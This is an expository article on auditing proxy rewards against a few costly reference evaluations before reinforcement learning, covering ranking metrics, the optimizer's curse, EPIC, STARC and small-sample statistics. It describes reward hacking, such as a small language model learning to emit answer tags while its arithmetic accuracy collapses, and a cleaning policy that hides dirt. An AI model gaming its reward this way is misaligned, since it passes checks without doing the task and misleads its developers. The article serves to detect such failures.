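# Checking cheap proxy rewards against a few expensive evaluations before reinforcement learning

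## The cheap score, the expensive evaluation and the audit between them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training requires hundreds of thousands or millions of scores, so each one must take little time and money to produce. Developers can rarely measure exactly what they want within those limits, so they use a stand-in called a proxy reward, such as a set of tests for a computer program, a language model that grades answers, or a rating of what a simulator predicts a robot would do. Before training, they can audit the proxy by scoring a limited number of examples with both the proxy and a slower evaluation that they trust more, then checking where the scores differ. Systematic work on such audits is recent, and much of the evidence comes from 2026 preprints that used small models or few tasks.

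A small open experiment on arithmetic shows the kind of failure an audit should catch. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, on 100 grade-school word problems. The prompt asked for step-by-step working and a final answer between a pair of tags, but the reward checked only for the tags. Over 100 training steps, the share of answers in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while the share of correct answers fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the change had happened by step 20, when format compliance was about 0.97 and accuracy was 0.060. The reward alone would not have revealed the fall in accuracy. This was one run with one random seed, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

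This is an example of reward hacking, in which training raises the proxy reward while the true objective stagnates or falls. Rewarding tags alone is an obviously poor proxy for correct arithmetic. The proxies people use in practice are much closer to the true objective, so their faults are harder to spot by inspection.

### Policies, updates and the price of a reward

The policy is the system being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing an action or output in each situation. The output might be text from a language model or a sequence of motor commands from a robot. A verifier is the program or model that checks the output and returns a number, called the reward.

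Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to train a policy from rewards. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the verifier scores each, and the trainer compares each score with the rest of the group. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) gives an answer's advantage as (r − μ)/(σ + ε), where r is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If three of eight answers have the tags and get a reward of 1, while the other five get 0, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each tagged answer then has an advantage of about +1.29 and each untagged one about −0.77. The update makes tagged answers more likely and untagged ones less likely, whether or not any of the arithmetic is right. Once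 all eight answers have the tags, every advantage is zero, and the reward does nothing to restore any accuracy the policy has lost.

A reinforcement learning run can require hundreds of thousands or even millions of rewards. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) uses a very simple reward, +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. Each training step samples eight answers to each of 128 prompts, which makes 1,024 rewards per step, or about 471,000 over the 460 steps used to train one of its models. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the language model Mellum2, lists 256 prompts per step, 16 answers per prompt and 500 steps for the longer of two runs, or about two million rewards.

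Rewards take much longer to collect when a robot replaces the answer checker. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, reports 202 minutes for 180 physical trials, including scene resets, and presents this as fast. At that pace, a single robot would need more than four years of nonstop operation to deliver two million rewards. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of learned simulators, also notes that mistakes in the real environment can be impossible to undo and that adding more physical platforms is hard.

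A world model is a learned simulator that, in its classical form, takes the state at time t and an action and estimates the state at t + 1. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) describes how a policy can act inside one. The policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next camera frames, and the policy uses those frames to choose its next action. A second model can then score the predicted outcome, and that score can serve as a proxy reward. The proxy may be wrong because the world model predicted the wrong outcome or because the second model misjudged a correct prediction.

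### What can serve as the reference

A reference evaluation is an expensive evaluation of the same candidate that the proxy scores, and it is more trustworthy than the proxy. A candidate may be a single output, a sequence of actions or a whole policy. The reference does not need to be perfect, and it almost never is.

The exception is a setting where a program can compute the truth. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, each with a fixed list of possible values, which gives 124,416 combinations. An exact oracle can go through all of them and find, for every decision, each minimal set of features that suffices to produce it. The oracle then compares the features an explanation cites with those sets, so the score involves no judgement.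 Few of the tasks people want models to do can be laid out in a finite table, so the method has limited generality, as the authors acknowledge.

For robots, the obvious reference is to carry out the actions. In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked with policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They point out that what looks like a successful grasp in a predicted video may be an unstable grasp or a collision when executed. To learn when this happens, they built 32,000 pairs of a predicted video and an execution of the same actions from the same starting state. They ran the executions in a conventional physics simulator, which needs no operator. Such simulators also differ from reality, however, and *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that the gap is largest in scenes with much contact, soft objects or complex visuals.

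Evaluation on real hardware mostly takes people's time. *R2S-Eval* (2026) counts the time an operator spends running the robot, putting objects back, and watching and recording the outcome, and finds that the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of trials. Researchers in manipulation therefore typically compare policies on only 20 to 30 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), which draws lessons from a 2026 robot competition, concludes that real trials provide the evidence that matters in the end but are too expensive and too sparse to guide the many decisions along the way. Running a trial also doesn't settle how to score it. Kong and colleagues weight task progress at 0.35, correctness of the goal at 0.30, quality of manipulation at 0.20 and stability at 0.15, and multiply the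 sum by a safety factor. Another team could defend other weights and rank some of the same executions differently.

For computer programs, a stronger test suite is a natural reference. The verifiers used in training on code are less reliable than Arunkumar and colleagues suggest when they call the verifiers of mathematics and code exact. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared two suites for the same set of short Python tasks, one averaging 3.1 tests per task and the other 105.4, and sampled programs that passed the first but failed the second. The larger suite is not a superset of the smaller one, since the two share no tests on 313 of 378 tasks. Where a correct fix is known, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, runs the candidate and the fix on the same inputs and compares what they return. The API calls for such checks on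 49 tasks cost $14.36.

A stricter checker serves the same purpose for short answers. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) treats the verifier as software that has bugs, and calls the strict version an unproven operational stand-in for correctness. In a replay of 100 generated answers, one open-source mathematics checker accepted 10 of the 60 that were wrong by Ray's standard. A stricter alternative accepted none of the wrong answers, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for the first.

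Human experts are still usually the final check, and they are slow. Rajan cites a programming benchmark whose maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours on a repair that fixed or retired 480 of its 731 tasks. Experts also make mistakes. In the arithmetic experiment above, the experimenter labelled 50 answers by hand to check a language model that was to act as judge. The experimenter and the model disagreed on two answers, and the human label was wrong both times. One label was 3546 when the answer was 3456.

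Where no oracle, execution or test exists, developers can fall back on a panel of stronger models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied medical and scientific answers graded against rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. Their reference was a panel of three frontier models from different companies, which they describe as "a stronger reference, not ground truth". Each panel member agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. The panel requires three calls to a frontier model for every criterion of every answer. A panel that applies the same rubric as the proxy also cannot detect problems that the rubric doesn't cover.

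### The audit as a procedure

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a small audit of a proxy reward for cleaning a simulated floor. It compares two short policies written by hand before any training, one that conceals any dirt it stands on and one that carries the dirt to a bin. Each policy ran for 40 steps on each of 20 random layouts. The concealing policy averaged 24.0 on the proxy reward and 0.0 on the true reward, while the cleaning policy averaged 23.9 and 3.6. The proxy therefore gives a learner no reason to prefer cleaning to hiding dirt.

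In a larger audit, choosing the candidates takes the most thought. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the starting policy (the policy before reinforcement learning), so the audit covered errors that policy already makes. Arunkumar and colleagues instead generated explanations for 60 contexts without using a policy. They controlled the contents exactly, making some explanations faithful, some partial, some padded with irrelevant features and some with the wrong decision. This method can cover faults that the starting policy does not yet produce, but it may waste effort on faults that no policy will ever produce. With either method, the candidates should resemble the material of the coming run. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) stresses this for learned reward models, which developers should evaluate on prompts close to those they will train on.

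Candidates can also be entire policies. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, start from the observation that reinforcement learning has no direct analogue of the validation set with which other branches of machine learning choose between models. They took 45 policies for each of two simulated locomotion tasks, ran each policy 128 times inside a learned world model, and compared the results with 50 episodes in the environment itself. (That environment is a physics simulator too, so the reference is "real" only relative to the learned model.)

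The proxy and the evaluation then score the same candidates, under conditions as similar as the setting allows. If the proxy rates a grasp from one starting position and the robot attempts it from another, a disagreement between the two scores is weak evidence about the proxy's accuracy.

Selection error measures whether the proxy ranks candidates in the right order. It is the share of candidate pairs with different reference values in which the proxy scores the worse candidate higher, with ties counting one half. The signed gap, which measures level, is the mean proxy score minus the mean reference score. A proxy is optimistic if the gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. Arunkumar and colleagues audited a verifier that checks only whether an explanation names the right decision and found a selection error of 0.504, which is about what random choice between a faithful and an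 unfaithful explanation would give.

What remains is to accept the proxy, correct it or reject it. Mahmoud and colleagues scored several cheaper models against their panel on 2,000 training prompts. The best of the affordable ones agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria, and a weaker one on 76 to 83%, depending on the field. A developer would take the first. The authors trained against both to see what the difference costs, and with the weaker verifier the proxy reward kept climbing while the panel's reward levelled off. Ray's procedure is one of correction: collect the cases that the cheap checker accepts and the strict one rejects, add a check that closes the gap, and run the comparison again on fresh cases. Kong and colleagues decide candidate by candidate. A new trajectory replaces the existing training example only if its predicted advantage is large enough and a separate model,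 trained on past disagreements between prediction and execution, rates the risk of overestimation as low. Otherwise the old example stays. (Their policies then learn by imitating the selected trajectories, so this is a neighbour of reinforcement learning and tests the audit more than it tests optimisation against the reward.)

### Why before training, and what stays out of sight

Auditing a proxy before training can save developers from running training that they later have to discard. Arunkumar and colleagues needed about 30 hours on a laptop for their first set of training runs, which used a four-billion-parameter model, whereas their audit needs no policy model. An early audit also measures the proxy before any policy has adapted to it. During training, the policy's outputs drift towards whatever the proxy scores too highly, so a measurement taken then reflects both the proxy's faults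 and the policy's progress in finding them. Before training, the result depends only on the proxy, the reference and the chosen candidates, so developers can compare several verifiers on equal terms and keep the result for the next model.

An audit covers only the candidates in it, and a trained policy may produce outputs that the audit didn't include, so the proxy and the expensive evaluation can agree beforehand and then disagree during training. Zhang's audit predicted quite well on which tasks wrong programs would later be rewarded (a rank correlation of 0.80), but Zhang describes the result as a measure of exposure, not of the final damage. Damage also depends on the learner. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model against a faulty verifier and saw no clear harm. When they gave the same model longer preliminary training first, it got measurably worse with the same verifier.

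Monitoring during training can catch some of what an audit misses. Mahmoud and colleagues saw the two rewards diverge because they had their panel score 300 test prompts per field every 25 training iterations. Monitoring can also feed back into the reward. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) deals with how to use a fixed number of strong-verifier calls during a GRPO run: which of the outputs that passed the weak check to send to the strong one, and what reward to give an output that fails there. By then the expensive evaluation is part of the training signal, and the run is already costing money.

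Evaluation of the finished policy comes later still and measures the policy rather than the proxy reward. Kong and colleagues, for example, tested each trained policy in 2,000 simulated episodes. Such a test can reveal a bad proxy only after training has used the compute. It also needs data that was not used in training, so Ariq and Ahmad exclude their audit episodes from the training of both the world model and the policies.

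## Measures of whether a proxy ranks candidates correctly

Several measures can summarize how well an audit's paired scores agree, and a proxy that looks good on one can look bad on another. For example, five candidates, A to E, might have proxy scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 and reference scores of 0.4, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The proxy scores are exactly right for C and D and only 0.1 too high for B and E, but they rank A first when the reference scores rank it second from last.

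### From pairs to correlations

The simplest measures count pairs of candidates. Among pairs with different reference scores, let N₊ be the number the proxy orders correctly, N₋ the number it orders wrongly, and N₀ the number it ties. Selection error is (N₋ + N₀/2)/(N₊ + N₋ + N₀), and pairwise accuracy is one minus selection error. For example, five candidates with different reference scores make ten pairs. If the proxy wrongly places A above B, C and D but orders the other seven pairs correctly, selection error is 0.30 and pairwise accuracy is 0.70.

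Kendall's tau is (N₊ − N₋) divided by the number of all pairs, here (7 − 3)/10 = 0.40. It ranges from −1 for a reversed order to +1 for a perfect one. Without ties, it equals 1 − 2 × selection error, so it gives the same information on a different scale. In this example, a tau of 0.40 and an accuracy of 70% both mean that the proxy misorders three of the ten pairs, although the tau sounds worse.

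The treatment of ties matters when a verifier returns only pass or fail. Under the half-credit rule, a proxy that gives every candidate the same score has a selection error of 0.5, the same as choosing at random. *Ranking accuracy*, the usual measure for learned reward models, is stricter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* defines it as the share of cases in which the preferred output scores strictly higher than each of K rejected ones, so the same constant proxy would get zero. Random scores succeed half the time when K is 1 and a quarter of the time when K is 3, so accuracies for different K are not comparable. The measure is popular because people only have to judge which output they prefer, without giving numerical scores. It also counts every misranking as equally bad, which the same paper disputes.

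Spearman's correlation uses ranks and gives more weight to candidates that are far out of place. Without ties it is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of candidates and d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. A is three places too high, B, C and D are each one place too low, and E is where it should be. The squares sum to 12 and the correlation is 0.40. (That it equals tau is a coincidence of this example.)

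Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves. It is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it measures how close the points lie to a rising straight line. Here it is about 0.56, which looks better than 0.40, but nearly nine tenths of the covariance comes from E, which ranks last in both evaluations. Without E, the correlation among the other four is −0.14. A proxy can thus have a respectable correlation because the audit includes an obviously bad candidate, even if it doesn't help in choosing among the plausible ones.

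Two measures evaluate only the proxy's top-scoring candidate. Top-1 accuracy is the share of candidate groups in which that candidate also has the highest reference score, and in this single group it is 0. Top-1 regret is the highest reference score minus the reference score of the proxy's top candidate, or 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.30. Unlike top-1 accuracy, regret distinguishes small misses from large ones. If A's reference score were 0.69, top-1 accuracy would still be 0, but regret would be only 0.01.

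The mean proxy score is 0.62 and the mean reference score is 0.48, so the signed gap is +0.14 and the proxy overestimates on average. Most of the gap comes from A, whose proxy score is 0.5 too high.

A second proxy scores every candidate exactly 0.2 below the reference. Its signed gap of −0.20 is larger in size than the first proxy's, but it ranks all the candidates correctly.

| Measure | Question | First proxy | Second proxy |
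|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | How often does the proxy order two candidates correctly? | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Selection error | How often does it order them wrongly? | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Kendall's tau | By how much do correct pairs outnumber wrong ones? | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Spearman correlation | How closely do the two sets of ranks agree? | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Pearson correlation | How close are the scores to a rising straight line? | 0.56 | 1.00 |
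| Top-1 accuracy | Is the proxy's favourite the best candidate? | 0 | 1 |
| Top-1 regret | How much does taking the favourite cost? | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Signed gap | Are the scores too high or too low on average? | +0.14 | −0.20 |

A developer who looked only at level would pick the first proxy and end up with candidate A. The second proxy's error would not harm GRPO training, because subtracting the group's mean score removes a constant error. The error would matter if candidates had to reach a fixed threshold of 0.6, because the second proxy would then reject all five, although B and C deserve to pass.

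Real verifiers with similar average errors can also differ in how well they rank candidates. Arunkumar and colleagues audited two verifiers. The first could not tell apart related features within a group, and the second rewarded explanations for citing relevant features but did not penalise them for citing irrelevant ones. Their mean absolute errors were close, at 0.076 and 0.090, but their selection errors were 0.048 and 0.132. If selection error helps to predict damage in training, as these experiments suggest, the second verifier is more worrying.

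### The optimizer's curse

The highest of many proxy scores tends to overestimate its candidate's true value. Suppose each score is the candidate's true value plus a random error that averages zero over all candidates. The top candidate usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because its error happened to be large and positive, so the winners' errors average more than zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

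When three candidates are equally good and the errors in their scores are normally distributed, the highest score exceeds that candidate's true value by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. With 30 candidates, the excess is about two standard deviations. Real differences between the candidates reduce the excess, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They later corrected a mistake in their simulation (Smith and Winkler, 2007). If the true values of three candidates are one standard deviation apart, the expected excess is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally printed, and the best candidate gets the highest score 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. When candidates are close, the highest score is therefore least likely to belong to the best one and overstates its candidate's true value the most.

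If every score is equally noisy, taking the highest is still the best choice, and only the estimate of its value is wrong. When some scores are noisier than others, the choice also gets worse, because the noisiest candidates are the most likely to get extreme scores. Smith and Winkler's remedy is a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate towards the average for all candidates and pulls noisier estimates further. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician, mentions a paper on multilevel decision trees, published the year after Smith and Winkler's, that used the same approach.

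This adjustment can move candidate B ahead of candidate A. Suppose true values centre on 0.5, and the proxy's typical error is twice the spread of true values for candidates like A and half that spread for candidates like B. The standard formula then keeps 20% of the distance between A's score and 0.5, and 80% of the distance for B. A's score falls from 0.9 to 0.58 and B's from 0.8 to 0.74. The calculation requires knowing which kinds of candidate the proxy scores unreliably, which only reference evaluations can show.

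A high correlation does not rule out a bad choice, because correlation averages over all the candidates and the choice depends on one. If a proxy ranks 100 candidates perfectly except that it puts the worst one first, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are in the wrong order. The selection error is 0.02, tau is 0.96 and the Spearman correlation is 0.94, yet the proxy's top-ranked candidate is the worst of the 100. Small errors spread evenly over all the candidates do less harm. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with a Pearson correlation of 0.90, the top-ranked candidate among 100 lies on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean on the reference, compared with 2.5 for the truly best candidate. This loss is small even though the correlation is, if anything, lower. Correlation should therefore always be reported with top-1 regret or another measure confined to the top of the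 list.

### EPIC: comparing whole reward functions

The measures so far compare scores for finished candidates. In a task with many steps, such as steering a robot, a reward function can give a reward at every step, and its values may then be very different from the reference's even though both encourage exactly the same behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores such harmless differences and requires no policy training. Here a reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition from state s to state s′ through action a. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

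Three kinds of change to a reward function do not affect EPIC. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, and neither does adding a constant to the reward at every step, provided that episodes never end. The third change, potential shaping, also leaves the best policy the same. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition, so the system gains reward on entering a state with high Φ and loses it on leaving.

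A short calculation shows why shaping is harmless. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the system goes from a state with Φ = 1 to one with Φ = 5, then ends in one with Φ = 0. The first step adds 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5. The second adds −5, which is discounted to −4.5, so the total is −1. If the middle state has Φ = 20 instead, the steps add 17 and −18, and the total is still −1, so passing through a state with higher Φ gains nothing. Over a long episode, the discounted shaping terms sum to minus the Φ of the starting state, which no action can change.

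To remove shaping, EPIC converts each reward function to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over those draws. If shaping raises Φ(s), it lowers the reward for the transition out of s and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the two effects cancel. The last term removes constant shifts. EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. A correlation of 0.56, as in the five-candidate example, would give a distance of 0.47.

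Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from training on the wrong reward is at most 16K‖R‖₂/(1 − γ) times the EPIC distance. Here ‖R‖₂ is a measure of the size of the true rewards, and K grows when the collection under-represents transitions that the trained policies make. The loss therefore goes to zero as the distance does, but the bound is very loose. For a world with 100 states and four actions, K can be as large as 40,000 even when the collection covers all transitions evenly.

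In practice, smaller distances went with better policies. In a simulated maze, two learned reward functions had distances of about 0.04 and 0.07 from the true one, and policies trained on them earned true returns of about −5.5, compared with −5.2 for training on the true reward. Two others had distances of about 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies earned −27 and −31. These two reward functions also gave much worse results in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

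The same experiments include Mirage, a reward function built to defeat the method. It matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, where the reward is higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 over transitions from random behaviour and practically zero over transitions from an expert, because neither policy often went near that state. Mirage therefore looked better than any of the learned rewards on both measurements, but a policy trained on it scored −30.4. The fault showed only over transitions from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which got past the wall and then strayed, giving a distance of 0.397.

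### STARC: measuring distance in a known environment

EPIC does not depend on how the environment responds to actions, so its result carries over to other environments. However, a distance that leaves out the environment cannot show when a difference between two reward functions is harmless in a given environment. For example, if actions have no effect on what happens, all policies earn the same reward and the loss is zero, however far apart the two reward functions are. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a family of distances for one particular environment.

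This lets them ignore a further kind of change, called S′-redistribution, which alters the rewards for an action's possible next states but keeps their expected value the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both states gives the same average as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other, so switching between them doesn't change any policy's expected return. By an earlier theorem, two reward functions put all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution, so a distance should ignore only these three changes.

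To compute a STARC distance between two rewards, one removes shaping and redistribution from each, divides each by a measure of its size to remove scaling, and measures how far apart the results are. One way to remove shaping and redistribution is to replace each reward with the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the possible next states S′, where V(s) is the expected total discounted reward from state s under some fixed policy. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies identically.

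Skalse and colleagues also prove bounds in both directions. A small distance between two reward functions guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large distance means that some change of policy raises return under one reward but substantially lowers it under the other. They express the loss as a share of the gap in return between the best and worst policies, and show that EPIC gives no such guarantee. A reward function can have large values even when all policies earn similar returns, and a bound that scales with the size of those values is then uninformative.

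The main experiment on STARC distances compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. This is a useful improvement, but the environments had only 32 states and were far from the tasks for which people need proxies. In a continuous simulation of a robot arm, sampling noise produced an estimated distance of 0.90 between a reward and its shaped copy, although the true distance was zero. Like the second proxy in the table, the estimates had the wrong level but still ranked the other reward functions in the expected order.

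### Ranking policies without a reference reward

EPIC and STARC both require the true reward function or a good substitute, and a developer who had either would often not need a proxy. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), which replaces the true reward function with pairs of trajectories that begin in the same state, one preferred and one rejected.

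PPAC builds a ranked list of policies and tests whether the proxy ranks them in the same order. It first trains a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories, and this policy becomes the bottom of the list. It then uses the preferred trajectories to estimate how good each action is if the expert takes over afterwards. It improves the bottom policy in small steps, each time raising the probability of actions whose estimated value is above the policy's average. In theory, every step produces a better policy, until the last one matches the expert. PPAC runs a selection of these policies from each starting state, adds up the proxy rewards for each run, and computes the Spearman correlation between the proxy's order and the constructed one.

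Wang and colleagues tested the measure on a grid world with a locked door and on a simulated running robot, using five hand-made reward functions for each. On the grid world, the true reward and a shaped copy both scored 0.98, while versions with a small and a large bonus for an irrelevant second goal scored 0.64 and 0.48. A measure based only on pairwise preferences gave all four a perfect 1.0. On the running robot, a STARC distance placed the shaped copy further from the true reward than the version with the small bonus, which in theory cannot happen with exact distances.

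The comparison covers only two tasks, and the experimenters decided the correct order of the reward functions, so it is suggestive at best. The negative scores also need careful interpretation. A constant reward is the same at every step, yet it scored −0.94 on the grid world, probably because slower policies take more steps and so collect more of it. The construction also assumes that the preferred trajectories come from an optimal policy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that too few comparisons can make the estimate of the expert's values inaccurate, and that a high score is evidence for the proxy only within the region those trajectories cover.

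### What a sparse audit lacks

Coverage is the requirement that most often rules these methods out. EPIC's standard form averages over moves from any state to any other, including impossible ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a ten-by-ten grid, which has at least 10,000 transitions if every square connects to every other. An agent that can only step to a neighbouring square will see fewer than 400.

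An experiment in the paper that introduced SRRD, another reward distance, shows how missing transitions affect EPIC. It assigned a reward of 1 to every move among eight states, added random shaping, and computed EPIC's standard form for one transition 1,000 times. With every transition in the sample, the result was the same each time, as it should be. With a third missing, its standard deviation was 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36, several times the original reward. The shaping no longer cancels because the averages leave out some of the terms that would cancel it. SRRD is more stable because it builds its averages from the kinds of transition that occur in the sample, but it still requires a reward for each one. STARC avoids averaging over impossible moves, but it needs value functions, and in a large environment computing these can take nearly as much computation as training a policy.

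An audit with 20 or 30 robot trials has none of this. It usually has one reference score for each whole trial, and the reference scores for transitions that did not occur are unknown. PPAC does not need such scores, but it does need near-optimal demonstrations and a way to run a series of policies.

In some simple cases, the elaborate methods reduce to a simpler one. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares two rewards. The proxy is a model's score for how well an image matches a description, and the reference gives a reward only when the system reaches a goal. Because both rewards depend only on the state reached, the EPIC distance depends only on their Pearson correlation.

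Developers with a small audit can correlate the proxy's total scores over whole episodes with the reference's, a method Gleave and colleagues tested as a baseline. This works if all episodes start in the same state, since shaping then adds nearly the same amount to every total. If the starting states vary, shaping alone can push the measured distance between two rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. In one of their tests, it made two equivalent rewards come out 0.56 apart. Developers who can run only a few reference evaluations should therefore compare candidates that share a starting state or prompt before combining results across starting points.

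## How many reference evaluations an audit needs, and where to spend them

A few dozen reference evaluations are usually enough to distinguish a good proxy from a useless one, but rarely from a mediocre one. Suppose a proxy correctly ranks 17 of 20 separate pairs of candidates, for an observed accuracy of 85%. A proxy with a true accuracy of 70% would do at least as well about one time in nine.

### What a small sample can say

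The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for a true rate. For an observed share p̂ among n independent cases, it runs between

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 17 correct pairs out of 20, the interval is about 64% to 95%. With 170 out of 200, it is about 79% to 89%. Ten times as many pairs make the interval only about three times narrower, because its width shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size.

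The simpler textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), runs from 69% to 101% for the 20 pairs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that such intervals miss the true value too often in small evaluations, and recommends Wilson or simple Bayesian intervals instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends Wilson intervals for small sets of pass-or-fail results. In Arawjo's simulations, bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, were too narrow nearly everywhere below 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

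An audit that finds no failures also leaves the failure rate uncertain. If a proxy fails at a rate q, the probability of seeing no failures in 50 independent trials is (1 − q)⁵⁰, which is still 5% when q is 5.8%. Zero failures in 50 trials therefore shows only that the failure rate is below about 6%, with 95% confidence. At a 6% rate, a run with two million rewards could contain 120,000 wrong ones even before the policy learns to exploit the proxy's errors. Lowering this limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure.

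These calculations assume independent cases, but pairs that share a candidate are not independent. Suppose a proxy ranks 20 candidates, which make 190 pairs, and its only mistake is to put the worst candidate first. It then gets 19 pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 171 out of 190, or 90%. Without that candidate in the sample, its accuracy would have been 100%. The Wilson formula with n = 190 gives an interval of 85% to 94%, which is far too narrow because the result depended on whether one candidate was drawn.

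One remedy is to use each candidate only once, which leaves ten pairs. Another is to keep all the pairs but calculate the standard error from the share of each candidate's pairs that the proxy orders correctly. The standard error is twice the standard deviation of those shares, divided by the square root of the number of candidates. In this example, it is about 0.09, compared with 0.02 if the pairs were independent. Arawjo had to reformulate several rank-based tests because an item's rank similarly depends on every other item in the sample. Answers to the same prompt also tend to succeed or fail together, so 100 answers to ten prompts may provide little more information than ten independent cases.

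### Sharpening an estimate with cheap scores

Reference scores are scarce, but a developer can get as many proxy scores as needed and use them to estimate the average reference score more precisely. If the audited candidates happen to have higher proxy scores than the rest of the pool, and the two scores tend to rise together, then the sample's average reference score is probably too high. A control variate is an easily computed quantity used to correct for this kind of chance error.

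Let r be a candidate's reference score, f its proxy score, and m the mean proxy score over the whole pool. The method replaces each audited r with r − β(f − m), where the coefficient β sets the size of the correction. In a random sample, f − m averages zero in expectation, so the correction introduces no bias even if the proxy is much too optimistic. If both scores have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the corrected score is

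1 + β² − 2ρβ = (1 − ρ²) + (β − ρ)²

The last term disappears when β = ρ, so the best coefficient reduces the variance from 1 to 1 − ρ². With a coefficient of one, the variance is 2(1 − ρ), which exceeds 1 when ρ is below 0.5 because the correction then adds more noise than it removes.

| Correlation | Variance with the best coefficient | Variance with coefficient one | What 20 references are worth, best coefficient | What 20 references are worth, coefficient one |
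|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.40 | 22 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 27 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 39 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 105 | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.9, 20 references give about as much precision as 100 would without the proxy, and the choice of coefficient hardly matters. At 0.3, the best coefficient is equivalent to adding only two references, and a coefficient of one is equivalent to losing nearly six. These figures assume that the pool is large enough for the error in m to be negligible.

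If the two scores have different standard deviations, the best coefficient is ρ times the reference's standard deviation divided by the proxy's, and the saving stays the same. A coefficient of one is more sensitive to this difference. If the proxy's standard deviation is twice the reference's, using a coefficient of one doesn't help at any correlation below 1.

A coefficient of one gives the basic form of prediction-powered inference, a framework for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023, *Prediction-Powered Inference*). To estimate the mean reference score, it takes the average proxy score over the large pool and subtracts the average signed gap (proxy minus reference) in the audited sample. Suppose the proxy averages 0.70 over 2,000 programs. On another 25 programs, drawn at random from the same source, the proxy averages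 0.72 and the reference averages 0.60. The signed gap is +0.12, so the estimated mean reference score is 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58.

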